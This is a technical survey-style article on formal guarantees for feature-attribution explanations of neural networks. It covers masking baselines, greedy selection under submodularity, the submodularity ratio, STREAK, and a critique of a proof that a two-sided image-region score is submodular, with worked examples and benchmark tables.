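# Formal guarantees for explanations of neural networks, and whether their assumptions hold

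## What a formal guarantee for an explanation says

An explanation of a neural network is an account of why it produced a particular output, such as which pixels of an image, words of a text or internal components made the difference. The dozens of proposed methods for computing explanations often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Usually there is no known correct explanation to check them against. Partly for that reason, many methods come with a theorem, for example that the chosen pixels are close to the best possible choice, that the scores add up to the output, or that the explanation is stable under small changes. Each theorem's guarantee applies only to networks that meet its premises,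 and the networks people train may not.

### Masking and the value function

We can treat a network as a function f that turns an input x into a number. An image classifier outputs one number per class, and an explanation concerns one of these, such as the number for "goldfish". The input has n parts, such as pixels, larger regions of an image, or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). An attribution gives each part a score for how much it contributed to the output. Other methods return a ranking of the parts or a small set of them.

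Many of these methods work by removing parts of the input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that three choices suffice to describe 26 of them: how to remove parts, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to condense the measurements into scores or a set. Removal is difficult because f needs a complete input. Methods usually handle this by masking, which replaces the removed parts with values from a baseline, a reference input chosen to represent missing content. Baselines have included black pixels, an average image, a blurred copy of the input and samples of real data.

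Masking defines the value function, the central object of this subject. For a set S of parts, v(S) is the network's output when the parts in S keep their true values and all others take the baseline's. With n parts there are 2ⁿ sets, so v consists of 2ⁿ outputs for one input. Some methods average over many baselines instead of using one, and others average over realistic inputs that agree with x on S. Sarpong and Commey point out that when the baselines are drawn from the data, these two averages agree only if the input parts are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

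The choice of baseline can change the scores an explanation gives. Sarpong and Commey use the example f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1,1). With the baseline (0,0), changing either variable alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, and two standard methods, integrated gradients and the Shapley value, give each variable a score of ½. With the baseline (1,0), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Both results are correct because they explain the change in output from different starting points.

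A neutral baseline would remove the difficulty, but one is hard to find. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, gave image classifiers pictures consisting only of the baseline, and for most baselines the classifiers still confidently predicted a class. Ordinary language models, which generate text one token at a time, raise the same problem because they have no token that means "no information", and a zero vector or a padding token is unlike anything in their training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that does have such a token, because its training includes filling in masked tokens at every position, which teaches it to treat the mask token as "no information".

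### A three-input example

A network small enough to check by hand will be useful throughout. Let ReLU(z) = max(0, z), the standard building block of modern networks, and let

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = max(x₁, x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1).

Since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), this is a tiny ReLU network. The input to explain is (1,1,1) and the baseline is (0,0,0).

| Parts shown, S | Masked input | max(x₁, x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1) | v(S) |
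|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | (1,0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {2} | (0,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {3} | (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | (1,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {1,3} | (1,0,1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| {2,3} | (0,1,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Inputs 1 and 2 are redundant: each is worth 1 alone, and together they are still worth 1. Inputs 1 and 3 need each other, because input 3 is worth nothing until input 1 is present. The interaction of two parts i and j puts a number on this:

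v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

For inputs 1 and 2 it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For inputs 1 and 3 it is 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = +1, and for inputs 2 and 3 it is 0. These values are the same whether or not the remaining input is present. Real networks also mix redundancy and mutual need, but with far more parts, and this mixture causes most of the problems described in later sections.

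### Insertion and deletion curves

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network actually computes rather than what a person finds plausible. For images, two common measures come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion curve shows the probability of the class as pixels are removed from the full image in order of claimed importance. A good ranking makes the probability fall fast, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion curve shows the probability as pixels are added to an empty or blurred image in the same order, and a large area under it is good.

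In the three-input example, the best ranking for insertion, which shows what suffices, is not the best for deletion, which shows what is necessary. Inserting the inputs in the order 1, 3, 2 gives the values 1, 2, 2, and no other order does as well. But deleting them in that order gives 1, 1, 0, because input 2 substitutes for input 1 after input 1 is removed. The order 1, 2, 3 is better for deletion because it removes both redundant inputs first, giving 1, 0, 0.

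The curves also have the baseline problem. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that masking can add spurious evidence. For example, a classifier may mistake an oval patch of image on a plain background for a balloon. Picard and colleagues later scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and varied only the baseline. This reshuffled the methods' ranking by deletion score. The insertion ranking looked steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the network's training distribution. They also proved that this instability occurs even in linear models. Integrated gradients is among the methods with the best possible deletion score when the baseline is zero, but the plain gradient and an averaged version of it score best when the baseline is uniform noise. A high insertion or deletion score therefore reflects both the explanation and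 the baseline.

### The four pieces of a guarantee

A guarantee has an object (the function it is about), premises, a conclusion, and a set of inputs that it covers. All four are easy to see in a theorem by Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. In one of their examples, a classifier recognises a goldfish from the quarter of the image that an explanation selected, but adding one more patch changes the prediction to "axolotl". They wanted a guarantee against such changes. Checking every selection that contains the explanation's is impractical, because there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them when the explanation selects k of n parts.

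Xue and colleagues assume that switching a single part on or off changes each class probability by at most λ. They conclude that the predicted class stays the same when up to (p₁ − p₂)/(2λ) parts are added to the explanation, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities on the masked image. Trained networks do not come with a usable λ, so they build a classifier that runs the original network on many copies of the input, keeping each part with probability λ, and averages the outputs. This averaged classifier meets the assumption by construction, and the theorem applies to it, not to the original network. The theorem covers any single input, but the user must compute the radius, (p₁ − p₂)/(2λ), separately for each one.

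The last piece is the scope of the conclusion, which may hold for one input, for every input within some region, or only on average over a data distribution. The premises can change with the scope. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) studied sets of features that, when held fixed, preserve a prediction with high probability. They proved that the value functions for a single prediction lack the regular structure that efficient algorithms use, while versions averaged over inputs can have it.

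*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) examined published guarantees for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and found that papers rarely state their assumptions about neural networks. When a guarantee with unstated assumptions fails, it is unclear whether the network was responsible.

The guarantees for explanations fall into six broad kinds:

- Near-optimal selection: a cheap search finds a set of parts whose value is at least a stated fraction of the best possible.
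- Axioms: the scores obey certain rules, such as adding up to the output minus the baseline's output, and sometimes only one method obeys them all.
- Stability: a small change to the input or to the selected set changes the explanation or the prediction by no more than a stated amount.
- Estimation error: scores computed from a sample of masks lie within a stated distance of the exact scores.
- Certification: a program proves that the explanation holds throughout a region of inputs, as *FAME* (2026) does for a ResNet on the small images of the CIFAR-10 collection, where exact methods are intractable.
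- Recovery of hidden features: under assumptions about how a network's internal activity arises, a method finds the features that generated it.

### Four ways a guarantee can disappoint

A guarantee's premise may be false. The well-known guarantee for greedy selection, which always adds the part that raises the score most, requires diminishing returns, meaning that a part must never help more when it joins a larger set. The three-input example violates this condition because input 3 adds 0 to the score of the empty set but 1 to the score of {1}. Several image methods maximise a score that rewards a set of regions for being both sufficient and necessary. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *PhaseWin* that this score has diminishing returns only in the degenerate case where the regions do not interact.

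A guarantee may also depend on a premise that nobody can check. One such premise is submodularity, or diminishing returns, which holds exactly when no interaction is positive. *Is submodularity testable?* (Seshadhri and Vondrák, 2010) points out that algorithms examine a tiny fraction of a function's 2ⁿ values, yet their guarantees depend on a property of all of them. It asks in what sense an algorithm uses submodularity if it cannot tell whether its input is submodular. A full check covers n(n−1)/2 · 2ⁿ⁻² "squares", each made of the four sets in one interaction. That is 6 squares for three inputs and about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ for an image cut into 50 regions.

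Random testing for submodularity can require too many evaluations to be practical. A tester must accept every submodular function and reject every function that differs from all submodular ones on at least a fraction ε of the sets, each with probability at least 2/3. *Submodularity Is Barely Testable* (Palit and Yoshida, 2026) proves that for small enough ε, every tester needs at least 2^(√n/5) evaluations, where n is the number of input regions. With 50 regions, this bound is less than three, so it doesn't rule out a practical test. If each pixel of a standard 224 × 224 image is a region, n is 50,176 and the bound is about 3 × 10¹³. But a single square with a positive interaction, which takes four runs of the network to check, is enough to disprove submodularity.

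The hardness result is limited in practice because it depends only on how many values are wrong, regardless of the size of the errors. The non-submodular functions in Palit and Yoshida's construction differ from submodular ones by 2¹⁻ⁿ on a quarter of the sets, which would hardly affect a search algorithm. Palit and Yoshida note that testing whether a function is close to submodular on average takes a number of evaluations that does not grow with n. An auditor who can accept an approximately submodular function is therefore better placed than the hardness result suggests, provided that the guarantee in use still holds under the same kind of approximation.

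A guarantee can also be true but vacuous, meaning that its bound excludes nothing of interest. In the theorem of Xue and colleagues, the gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so the certified number of additional parts is at most 1/(2λ). Here λ is the fraction of parts that the averaged classifier keeps in each copy. If it keeps a quarter of them, the limit is two. To certify ten, it must keep at most one part in twenty, and its accuracy falls well before λ is that small. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, attribute this weakness to the proof, which uses a bound on the classifier's sensitivity everywhere to draw a conclusion about the neighbourhood of one explanation.

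Finally, a guarantee may cover the wrong network or the wrong property for the user's purpose. Jin and colleagues make the first complaint about smoothing as well, because the certificate applies to the averaged classifier and not to the original network, which a user may deploy instead. On the second, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions can add up exactly as promised and still do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds when one feature changes.

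Of these four, the false premise is the easiest to read too much into, because a theorem's conclusion may be true even when its premise is false. Gu and colleagues, who disproved the premise for greedy selection, also found that greedy selection works very well. They tested it with the image–text model CLIP ViT-L/14 on 5,000 correctly classified photographs, each cut into 50 regions. Its insertion area was 0.82, against 0.68 for the best method that does not search over sets of regions, and its deletion area was 0.14, against 0.26.

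Their explanation is that the insertion curve rewards early gains, and greedy selection takes the largest gain available at every step. Some of the method's lead is therefore built into the measure. The method still clearly finds regions to which the network responds, but the theorem no longer explains that success or guarantees a minimum level of performance on a new image or network. The evidence for the method now consists of measurements made with particular models and a particular way of masking.

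## The guarantee for greedy selection

Greedy selection starts with the empty set and keeps adding the part that raises the value function v most, until it has k parts. To choose 5 regions from an image cut into 30, it runs the network 140 times, whereas an exhaustive search would run it on all 142,506 sets of five. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, under certain conditions, greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best value achievable with k parts.

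### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has two main premises. The value function must be monotone, which means that showing more parts never lowers it: v(A) ≤ v(B) whenever B contains A. It must also be submodular. In symbols, diminishing returns mean that for every such A and B and every part j outside B,

v(A ∪ {j}) − v(A) ≥ v(B ∪ {j}) − v(B).

A minor premise is that the empty set has a value of at least zero, which always holds when v is a class probability. Let S\* be the best set of k parts and Sₖ the set that greedy selection finds. Then

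v(Sₖ) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] · v(S\*) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · v(S\*),

where 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. The middle expression is slightly better for small sets: 75% for k = 2 and 67% for k = 5.

The proof compares the best set with Sᵢ, the greedy set after i steps, and uses each premise once:

- By monotonicity, v(S\*) ≤ v(S\* ∪ Sᵢ), because adding the greedy parts to the best set cannot lower its value.
- By submodularity, adding all of S\* to Sᵢ at once gains no more than the sum of what its k parts would each gain if added to Sᵢ alone.
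- By the greedy rule, none of these k separate gains exceeds v(Sᵢ₊₁) − v(Sᵢ), because the next step takes the largest gain available.

Together these give v(S\*) − v(Sᵢ) ≤ k · [v(Sᵢ₊₁) − v(Sᵢ)], so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best set. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the initial gap remains, which is less than 1/e of it. The initial gap is v(S\*) − v(∅), which is at most v(S\*) because v(∅) is not negative.

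The same argument applies when the search continues past k parts. Greedy selection reaches at least 86% of the value of the best set of k parts if it selects 2k parts, and at least 99% if it selects 5k.

Even when the premises hold, a constant fraction of the optimum can be a weak guarantee. Mussmann (2026), in *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning*, makes this point about choosing data points for a regression. A greedy search can achieve half of the best possible reduction in error and still leave many times more error than the best choice would. Similarly, for explanations, if the best five regions give a class a probability of 0.99, the theorem guarantees only 0.67 for the greedy five, which is 0.33 short of certainty instead of 0.01. If the best five give 0.70, the bound is 0.47, and the network may then predict a different class.

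### Replacing submodularity with a number

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, replaced the yes-or-no premise of submodularity with a number, the submodularity ratio γ. They studied linear regression, where the parts are candidate predictor variables and the value of a set is R², the fraction of the variance that those variables explain. R² is not submodular in general, yet greedy selection often works well on it. Their ratio compares the gains from adding the parts of a set S to a set L separately with the gain from adding them all together:

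γ = the minimum, over disjoint L and S, of Σ [v(L ∪ {j}) − v(L)] / [v(L ∪ S) − v(L)],

where the sum runs over the parts j in S. A monotone function is submodular exactly when γ = 1. Only the second step of the proof changes. The separate gains now add up to at least γ times the joint gain, each step closes at least γ/k of the gap, and the guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ). That is 39% for γ = 0.5 and just under 10% for γ = 0.1. A cleverer algorithm would not help in general: *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction for a given γ if its number of evaluations grows only polynomially with the number of parts.

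Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, added a second number, the curvature α. It measures how far a part's gain can shrink as the set grows: the gain never falls below 1 − α times what it was in a smaller set. The guarantee is then

(1/α) · (1 − e^(−αγ)).

When α = 1, the worst case, this is Das and Kempe's bound. For a submodular function with α = 0.5, the bound is 79% instead of 63%. For a supermodular function, α is 0 and the bound tends to γ. If γ is 0, the bound is 0 for any α. Bian and colleagues also proved that for every α and every positive γ, there are functions on which greedy selection does only as well as the bound guarantees.

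Using either bound requires knowing γ. In linear regression, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is a lower bound on γ and can be computed from the data. In Das and Kempe's experiments, γ was considerably larger than the eigenvalues suggested, which helps explain why greedy selection worked. A network under masking has no such matrix. *Greed is Still Good* (2018) proves that, in general, no algorithm can compute γ from polynomially many evaluations. The proof uses two functions that agree on every set except one but have different values of γ, so an algorithm has to find that set to tell them apart. A single pair L and S can prove that γ is small, but a modest number of evaluations cannot in general prove that it is large. The same is true of submodularity itself, which Palit and Yoshida showed is hard to test.

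Bian and colleagues showed that the guarantee holds with a less demanding version of γ, which considers only the sets L that greedy selection passes through and sets S of exactly k parts. One of those sets L is the empty set, so an exact calculation still needs the value of every set of k parts. For 30 regions and k = 5, that means 142,506 runs of the network, which a modern graphics card can do in minutes. But those runs also identify the best set, so a guarantee for an approximate one is no longer needed.

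The theorem can also be uninformative when a formula bounds γ from below. Mussmann simulated greedy selection from 1,000 random data points in 20 dimensions, a problem for which Bian and colleagues had derived bounds on both γ and α. The resulting guarantee gave no information about the best achievable error, even when only one point was selected.

### How greedy selection fails on the three-input example

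The three-input example is monotone but not submodular. With k = 2, inputs 1 and 2 tie for the first pick, each with a value of 1. If greedy selection takes input 1, it adds input 3 next and reaches the optimum of 2. If it takes input 2, neither remaining input adds anything, and it ends at 1, which is 50% of the optimum. The theorem would guarantee at least 75% for k = 2 if its premises held.

The weaker theorems don't help here. Take L = {2} and S = {1,3}. Adding input 1 or input 3 alone to L gains 0, but adding both raises the value from 1 to 2. The ratio is 0/1, so γ = 0 and the guarantee is 1 − e⁰ = 0. If γ is computed only along the greedy path, it is also 0 when the search starts with input 2. When the search starts with input 1, it is ½ and the guarantee is 39% of the optimal value, although the search finds the optimum.

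The zero reflects a real failure of greedy selection. If we multiply the second term of f by 100, a search that starts with input 2 still ends at 1, while {1,3} now reaches 101. The failure also doesn't depend on the tie. If we replace x₂ with 1.01x₂ inside the maximum, input 2 becomes the strict first choice and the search always ends at 1.01.

Trained classifiers can cause the same problem. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method that runs a classifier on many randomly masked copies of an input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. They compared it with a procedure that greedily removes the words that contribute most to a prediction, using classifiers whose important words they could read off directly. On decision trees, the greedy procedure recovered far fewer of these words than LIME, which found more than 90%. They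 explain that changing one word at a time often left a tree's prediction unchanged, so the procedure had no basis for choosing which word to remove.

### STREAK

Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues (2017), in *Streaming Weak Submodularity*, applied the theory of the submodularity ratio to explanations of neural networks. Their algorithm, STREAK, goes through an image's regions once, in random order, and keeps each region that raises the score by more than a threshold, until it has k regions. The right threshold isn't known in advance, so STREAK tries many at once. It returns the best of the resulting sets, or the best single region if that scores higher. The guarantee depends on the random order. Elenberg and colleagues proved that in the worst order, no one-pass algorithm with limited memory can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum, even when γ is 0.5. Users can meet this requirement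 for images by shuffling the regions.

They tested STREAK on Inception V3, an image classifier they had retrained to recognise five types of flower. They cut each photograph into at most 30 regions and searched for the 5 that gave the label the highest probability when the network received only those regions. STREAK ran about ten times faster than LIME, mainly because the network has to classify many masked images before LIME can fit its linear model. The only evidence on the quality of the explanations is a set of example photographs. In some of them, STREAK picked out the flower and some variants of LIME did not.

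The theorem states that the expected value of STREAK's set is at least

(1 − ε) · (γ/2) · (√(2 − e^(−γ/2)) − 1)²

times the optimum, where ε is a precision setting that the user can make small. In the best case, with γ = 1 and ε close to 0, this comes to about 0.016. So even if the best five regions gave the correct flower a probability of 1, the theorem would guarantee an expected probability of only 0.016, while a blind guess among five flowers is right with probability 0.2. At γ = 0.5 the figure drops to 0.003.

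For explanations this short, an observation in the appendix gives a stronger guarantee than the main theorem. The best single region scores at least γ/k of the optimum, and STREAK never returns anything that scores lower than that region. With k = 5 and γ = 1, this guarantees at least 0.2 of the optimum. The main theorem gives a stronger guarantee only when k exceeds 61, and these images have at most 30 regions.

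Elenberg and colleagues attribute the small constant to their proof. When the score is submodular, STREAK does the same computation as an earlier algorithm with a better guarantee, so its worst case must be better than their proof shows. A sharper proof would still need the theorem's assumptions, which the experiment on Inception V3 does not establish. The theorem assumes a monotone score, but they write that the network's score is "neither monotone nor sub-modular in general". They also call γ hard to compute and report no estimate of it for the network, since STREAK can run without it.

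The first step of the proof relies on monotonicity, which does not hold here. A region that STREAK accepts early may become evidence for another flower when combined with other regions, and STREAK never discards a region. Adding STREAK's regions to the best set could therefore lower its value.

In another experiment, Elenberg and colleagues used STREAK to choose the regions for LIME's linear model. The score was then the fit of a regression, which is monotone because adding a variable cannot make the fit worse. Das and Kempe developed their theory for this kind of score. However, the speed advantage disappeared, and a guarantee for this score would be about how well a linear model imitates the network around one image.

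### Scores that are submodular by construction

Some methods satisfy the guarantee's assumptions by using a score that is monotone and submodular for any network. A common choice is coverage, the total weight of all elements covered by at least one chosen item. A new item adds only the weight of elements that the others have not covered, so its gain never increases as the set grows.

Ribeiro and colleagues used coverage in submodular pick, a procedure that selects predictions to show to a person who has time to look at only a few. LIME first explains every prediction, which produces a table of weights with one row per prediction and one column per feature. A feature's importance is the square root of the sum of its absolute weights, and the coverage of a set of predictions is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. Greedy selection therefore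 reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

In one test, simulated users had to identify which of two equally accurate classifiers would do better on new data. When they saw only a few LIME explanations, those chosen by submodular pick helped much more than randomly chosen ones. But the 63% guarantee concerns coverage of LIME's table, and it would hold even if every weight in the table were wrong.

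*SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies coverage to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using information from neighbouring nodes. Its score combines the share of nodes that the chosen nodes influence with the share whose internal representations differ enough from those of the chosen nodes. Both are coverage measures. Yu and colleagues claim that greedy selection reaches half of the optimum, but their proof replaces the coverage measures with sums that count overlaps repeatedly, so it applies to a different score. For the selection step, the 1978 theorem guarantees 63% of the optimum under the original score. The algorithm adds nodes two at a time, and the 1978 proof also works for pairs when k is even.

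The evidence that the chosen nodes account for the prediction comes from a separate check and from measurements, not from the theorem. SliceGX runs the network on the selected subgraph alone, to see whether the prediction stays the same, and on the rest of the graph, to see whether it changes. If the greedy choice fails both tests, the algorithm swaps nodes until a subgraph passes, and the theorem does not cover the swapped set. On Cora, a standard citation network, removing the explanations lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.64 for the best of six other methods.

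In *Improving Attribution Methods by Learning Submodular Functions*, Manupriya, Menta and colleagues (2022) learned a score by training a second network to rate highly the pixels that several existing attribution methods highlight. This network is monotone and submodular because its weights are non-negative and its activation functions are increasing and concave. They then added pixels greedily and used each pixel's gain as its attribution, so a pixel that duplicates others receives little credit. The usual greedy guarantee holds for the learned score, but the score's connection to the original network depends on their assumption that the existing attributions are faithful to that network.

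A guarantee for a substitute score can carry over to the network if the score is close enough to v. If the two differ by at most δ on every set of k parts, greedy selection on the substitute finds a set whose value under v is at least (1 − 1/e) · v(S\*) − 1.63δ. In the three-input example, a score that counts how many of inputs 1 and 3 are present agrees with v on all three pairs, so δ = 0 for k = 2, and greedy selection on it always finds {1,3}. But verifying that δ = 0 requires evaluating v on all three pairs, which already shows which pair is best.

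## Do the scores of real networks show diminishing returns?

The greedy guarantee would apply directly to a trained network if a score computed from the network's own outputs were monotone and submodular. In *Less Is More*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed such a score for image classifiers and offered a proof that it meets both conditions. Two years later Gu and colleagues, including two of the 2024 authors, proved that a central part of the score is submodular only in a degenerate case.

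### A four-term score and its proof

The 2024 method cuts an image into regions and greedily maximises the sum of four terms:

- Consistency is the cosine similarity between the network's internal features for the selected regions and a target, such as its features for the full image.
- Collaboration is 1 minus the same similarity for the rest of the image, with the selected regions removed.
- Confidence measures how certain a second network, trained to estimate its own uncertainty, is about the selected regions.
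- Effectiveness rewards variety. It takes the distance from each selected region to the most similar other selected region, measured between their features, and adds these distances up.

Chen and colleagues state that the sum is monotone and submodular for regions that contribute to the interpretation. They conclude that greedy selection reaches 1 − 1/e of the best possible score.

For three of the terms (consistency, collaboration and confidence), the proof relies on regions being small. Chen and colleagues assume that the network is roughly linear around the masked image, so that adding a region changes the output by the gradient times the region. They treat this change as approximately zero. The region's gain is therefore about zero whether it is added to a small set or a larger one, and so the difference between the two gains is also about zero.

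But whether returns diminish depends on the sign of that difference. A linear approximation discards the curvature that determines the sign, so the same steps would also prove that the three terms have increasing returns.

The regions are not small either, since each covers 1/25 of the image in the experiments on bird photographs and 1/98 in those on faces. The gains from all 25 regions add up to the difference in score between an empty image and the full one, so they cannot all be negligible. The method forms its regions by ranking small patches with an existing attribution method and grouping them in that order. In a bird photograph, the four patches with the highest attribution therefore end up in the same region, and that region's effect is the least likely to be close to zero.

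The proof for effectiveness uses no approximation. Adding a region changes the score by that region's distance to the nearest selected region, minus the total amount by which it shortens the selected regions' own nearest distances. The first distance can only shrink as the set grows. Chen and colleagues argue that the amount subtracted can only grow, because a larger set contains more regions that might be close to the new one. They overlook that earlier additions may already have shortened those distances, so the new region may shorten them by less.

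An example with points on a line shows the error. In the set {0, 10}, each point's nearest neighbour is 10 away, so the nearest-neighbour distances sum to 20. Adding the point 1 makes the distances 1, 1 and 9, which sum to 11, a change of −9. In the larger set {−1, 0, 10}, the distances are 1, 1 and 10, which sum to 12. Adding the point 1 makes them 1, 1, 1 and 9, which also sum to 12, a change of 0. The gain from adding the same point is higher for the larger set, so returns increase, and the change of −9 shows that the term is not monotone. The same happens with cosine distance, which the method uses. For directions at −1, 0, 1 and 10 degrees, the gain rises from about −0.018 to −0.003.

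Removing the effectiveness term lowered the method's insertion score on Celeb-A, a collection of celebrity faces, from 0.58 to 0.26. But the example refutes only one step of the proof, because the four terms together could still be submodular if the other three compensated for effectiveness.

### Why a two-sided score cannot have diminishing returns

Two of the other three terms make that unlikely. Consistency rewards a set for being sufficient, and collaboration rewards it for being necessary. If v stands for the consistency term, the two add up, apart from a constant, to the two-sided score

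F(S) = v(S) + v(all) − v(all without S).

Gu and colleagues proved that if F is submodular, it is additive, meaning that each region contributes a fixed amount whatever else the set contains. Their proof starts from an identity. If we write F for a set and for its complement and add the two, everything cancels except

F(S) + F(all without S) = 2v(all).

Submodularity is equivalent to F(A) + F(B) ≥ F(A ∪ B) + F(A ∩ B) for all sets A and B, so the inequality also holds for the complements of A and B. By the identity, the value of each complement is 2v(all) minus the value of the original set. After substitution, the constants cancel and the minus signs reverse the inequality, which gives F(A) + F(B) ≤ F(A ∪ B) + F(A ∩ B), the condition for increasing returns. A function that satisfies both conditions is additive.

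More intuitively, the identity implies that a region adds exactly as much to F when it comes first as when it comes last. If returns never increase, the region must add that same amount at every position in between.

A simple example is a network that responds only when all three of its inputs are present. Then v is 1 for the full set and 0 for every other set, and F is 0 for the empty set, 1 for any one input, 1 for any two and 2 for all three. The successive gains are 1, 0 and 1, so returns first fall and then rise. The submodularity ratio γ doesn't restore the guarantee, because once one input is in the set, adding either of the others alone gains nothing while adding both gains 1, which makes γ = 0.

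The identity also implies that, for any network, image or baseline, exactly half of the non-zero interactions in F are positive, meaning they show increasing returns. For a pair of regions i and j, the interaction in F when the set S is present is the negative of their interaction when all regions except i, j and those in S are present. Each positive interaction is therefore matched by a negative one of equal size.

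F can be additive even when regions interact in v. In the three-input example, the interactions in v are −1 and +1, but they are the same in every context and so cancel in F. F is therefore additive, with contributions of 2, 1 and 1 from inputs 1, 2 and 3. This cancellation can help greedy search. When the second term of f is multiplied by 100, a search on v can still miss the best pair. Under F, the contributions become 101, 1 and 100, so greedy selection takes inputs 1 and 3.

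The theorem does not apply directly to the 2024 score, which also includes confidence and effectiveness. For the total to be submodular, those two terms would need a negative interaction large enough to cancel the positive one wherever consistency and collaboration together have a positive interaction. The 2024 proof gives no reason to expect this. It treats the gains in confidence as zero, and the example of points on a line shows that effectiveness can also have positive interactions.

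### What response curves can show

The theorem concerns F, so the network's plain response v could still have diminishing returns. Gu and colleagues describe a simple test. When greedy search maximises a submodular function, the gain never rises from one step to the next. The region picked at each step was also available one step earlier, when adding it would have gained at least as much. Greedy search picked another region then, so that region's gain was at least as large. The curve of the function's values along the search is therefore concave, and if any gain is larger than the one before it, the function is not submodular.

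A concave curve, by contrast, proves little about submodularity, because it includes only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ sets. In the three-input example, v is not submodular, but a search on v that starts with input 1 has gains of 1, 1 and 0, which never rise.

Gu and colleagues show the curves of two models for the same image. The curve for Grounding DINO, which finds objects named in a text, is roughly concave with some violations. The curve for Florence-2, which performs many vision tasks from text instructions, is convex, meaning that the gains keep rising. They conclude that neither diminishing nor increasing returns hold for image models in general.

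One image is weak evidence, and the test strictly applies only if the curve shows the function that the search maximised. These curves appear to show the model's response, v, during a search that maximised a two-sided score, F. F also counts how much the response falls when a region is removed, so the search may take a region that nothing else can replace before one that raises v more. The gains in v can therefore rise even if v is submodular.

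In an earlier version of the work, *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the same comparison inconsistently. They call Florence-2 "nearly globally supermodular" in the main text and "almost universally submodular" in an appendix, and describe its curve as "completely convex" in a caption. They also state the test in terms of the curve's running total, which is convex for every monotone function and so cannot distinguish submodular from supermodular functions. The 2026 version uses the curve itself.

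The convex curve is probably not typical of Florence-2. A convex curve that starts near 0 and ends at 1 or less has an area under it of at most about 0.5. Under greedy search, Florence-2's average insertion area was 0.77 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and 0.83 on RefCOCO, where the model has to find the object a phrase describes. Fewer than half of the COCO curves can be convex unless Florence-2 responds strongly to an empty image.

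In *Less is More* (2025), an extended version of the 2024 paper, Chen, Liang and colleagues used a larger sample of 1,000 correctly classified images for each of three models. They counted the steps at which revealing one more region changed the response by more than 0.5. Such jumps were more frequent in models with more parameters or more training data. The authors note that counting jumps is not a formal test of interaction, because a region that is important by itself also causes a jump.

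Measuring interactions in v directly would be practical. Each interaction takes four runs of the network, so 1,000 randomly chosen interactions take 4,000 runs per image, which is enough to estimate the share of positive interactions to within about three percentage points. These measurements could not establish that v is submodular, but they would give much more information than a single curve about how far v departs from submodularity.

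### Revealing more of an image can lower the response

The greedy theorem also requires the function to be monotone, and the evidence against this assumption is stronger. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that a few regions of an image can give the correct class a higher probability than the full image does.

The experiments of Gu and colleagues show the same effect on a larger scale. They used a greedy search to find regions that support the true class in 2,000 photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified. The highest probability that the true class reached during each search averaged 0.74. On the full image, its probability is below 0.5 because another class has a higher one. Adding the remaining regions therefore lowered the probability substantially on average.

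F probably falls as well. It falls whenever the selected regions give the true class a higher probability than the full image does and the rest of the image gives that class almost no probability. The average deletion area in this experiment was 0.02, which suggests that the rest of the image usually contributed little.

In the extended version, Chen and colleagues looked for sudden drops in the response of ImageBind, a model trained on images, sound and other kinds of data. Drops of more than 0.5 from adding a single region were more common among 1,000 misclassified images than among 1,000 correctly classified ones. One such drop shows that the response to that image is not monotone. The greedy guarantee is therefore less likely to apply to a model's mistakes, which are often the cases that most need explaining.

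### Greedy search still does well

Despite these failures, greedy search still outperforms other methods on insertion scores. The table compares it with RISE, which scores regions by averaging the model's response over many random masks, and with the best gradient-based method in each experiment. Chen and colleagues measured Swin-L and Vision Mamba, two image classifiers, using a variant of greedy search that builds the ranking from both ends. The other results come from Gu and colleagues.

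| Model and images | Greedy search | RISE | Best gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, correctly classified | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Swin-L, correctly classified | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Vision Mamba, correctly classified | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, misclassified, explaining the true class | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Grounding DINO, correctly detected objects in COCO | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
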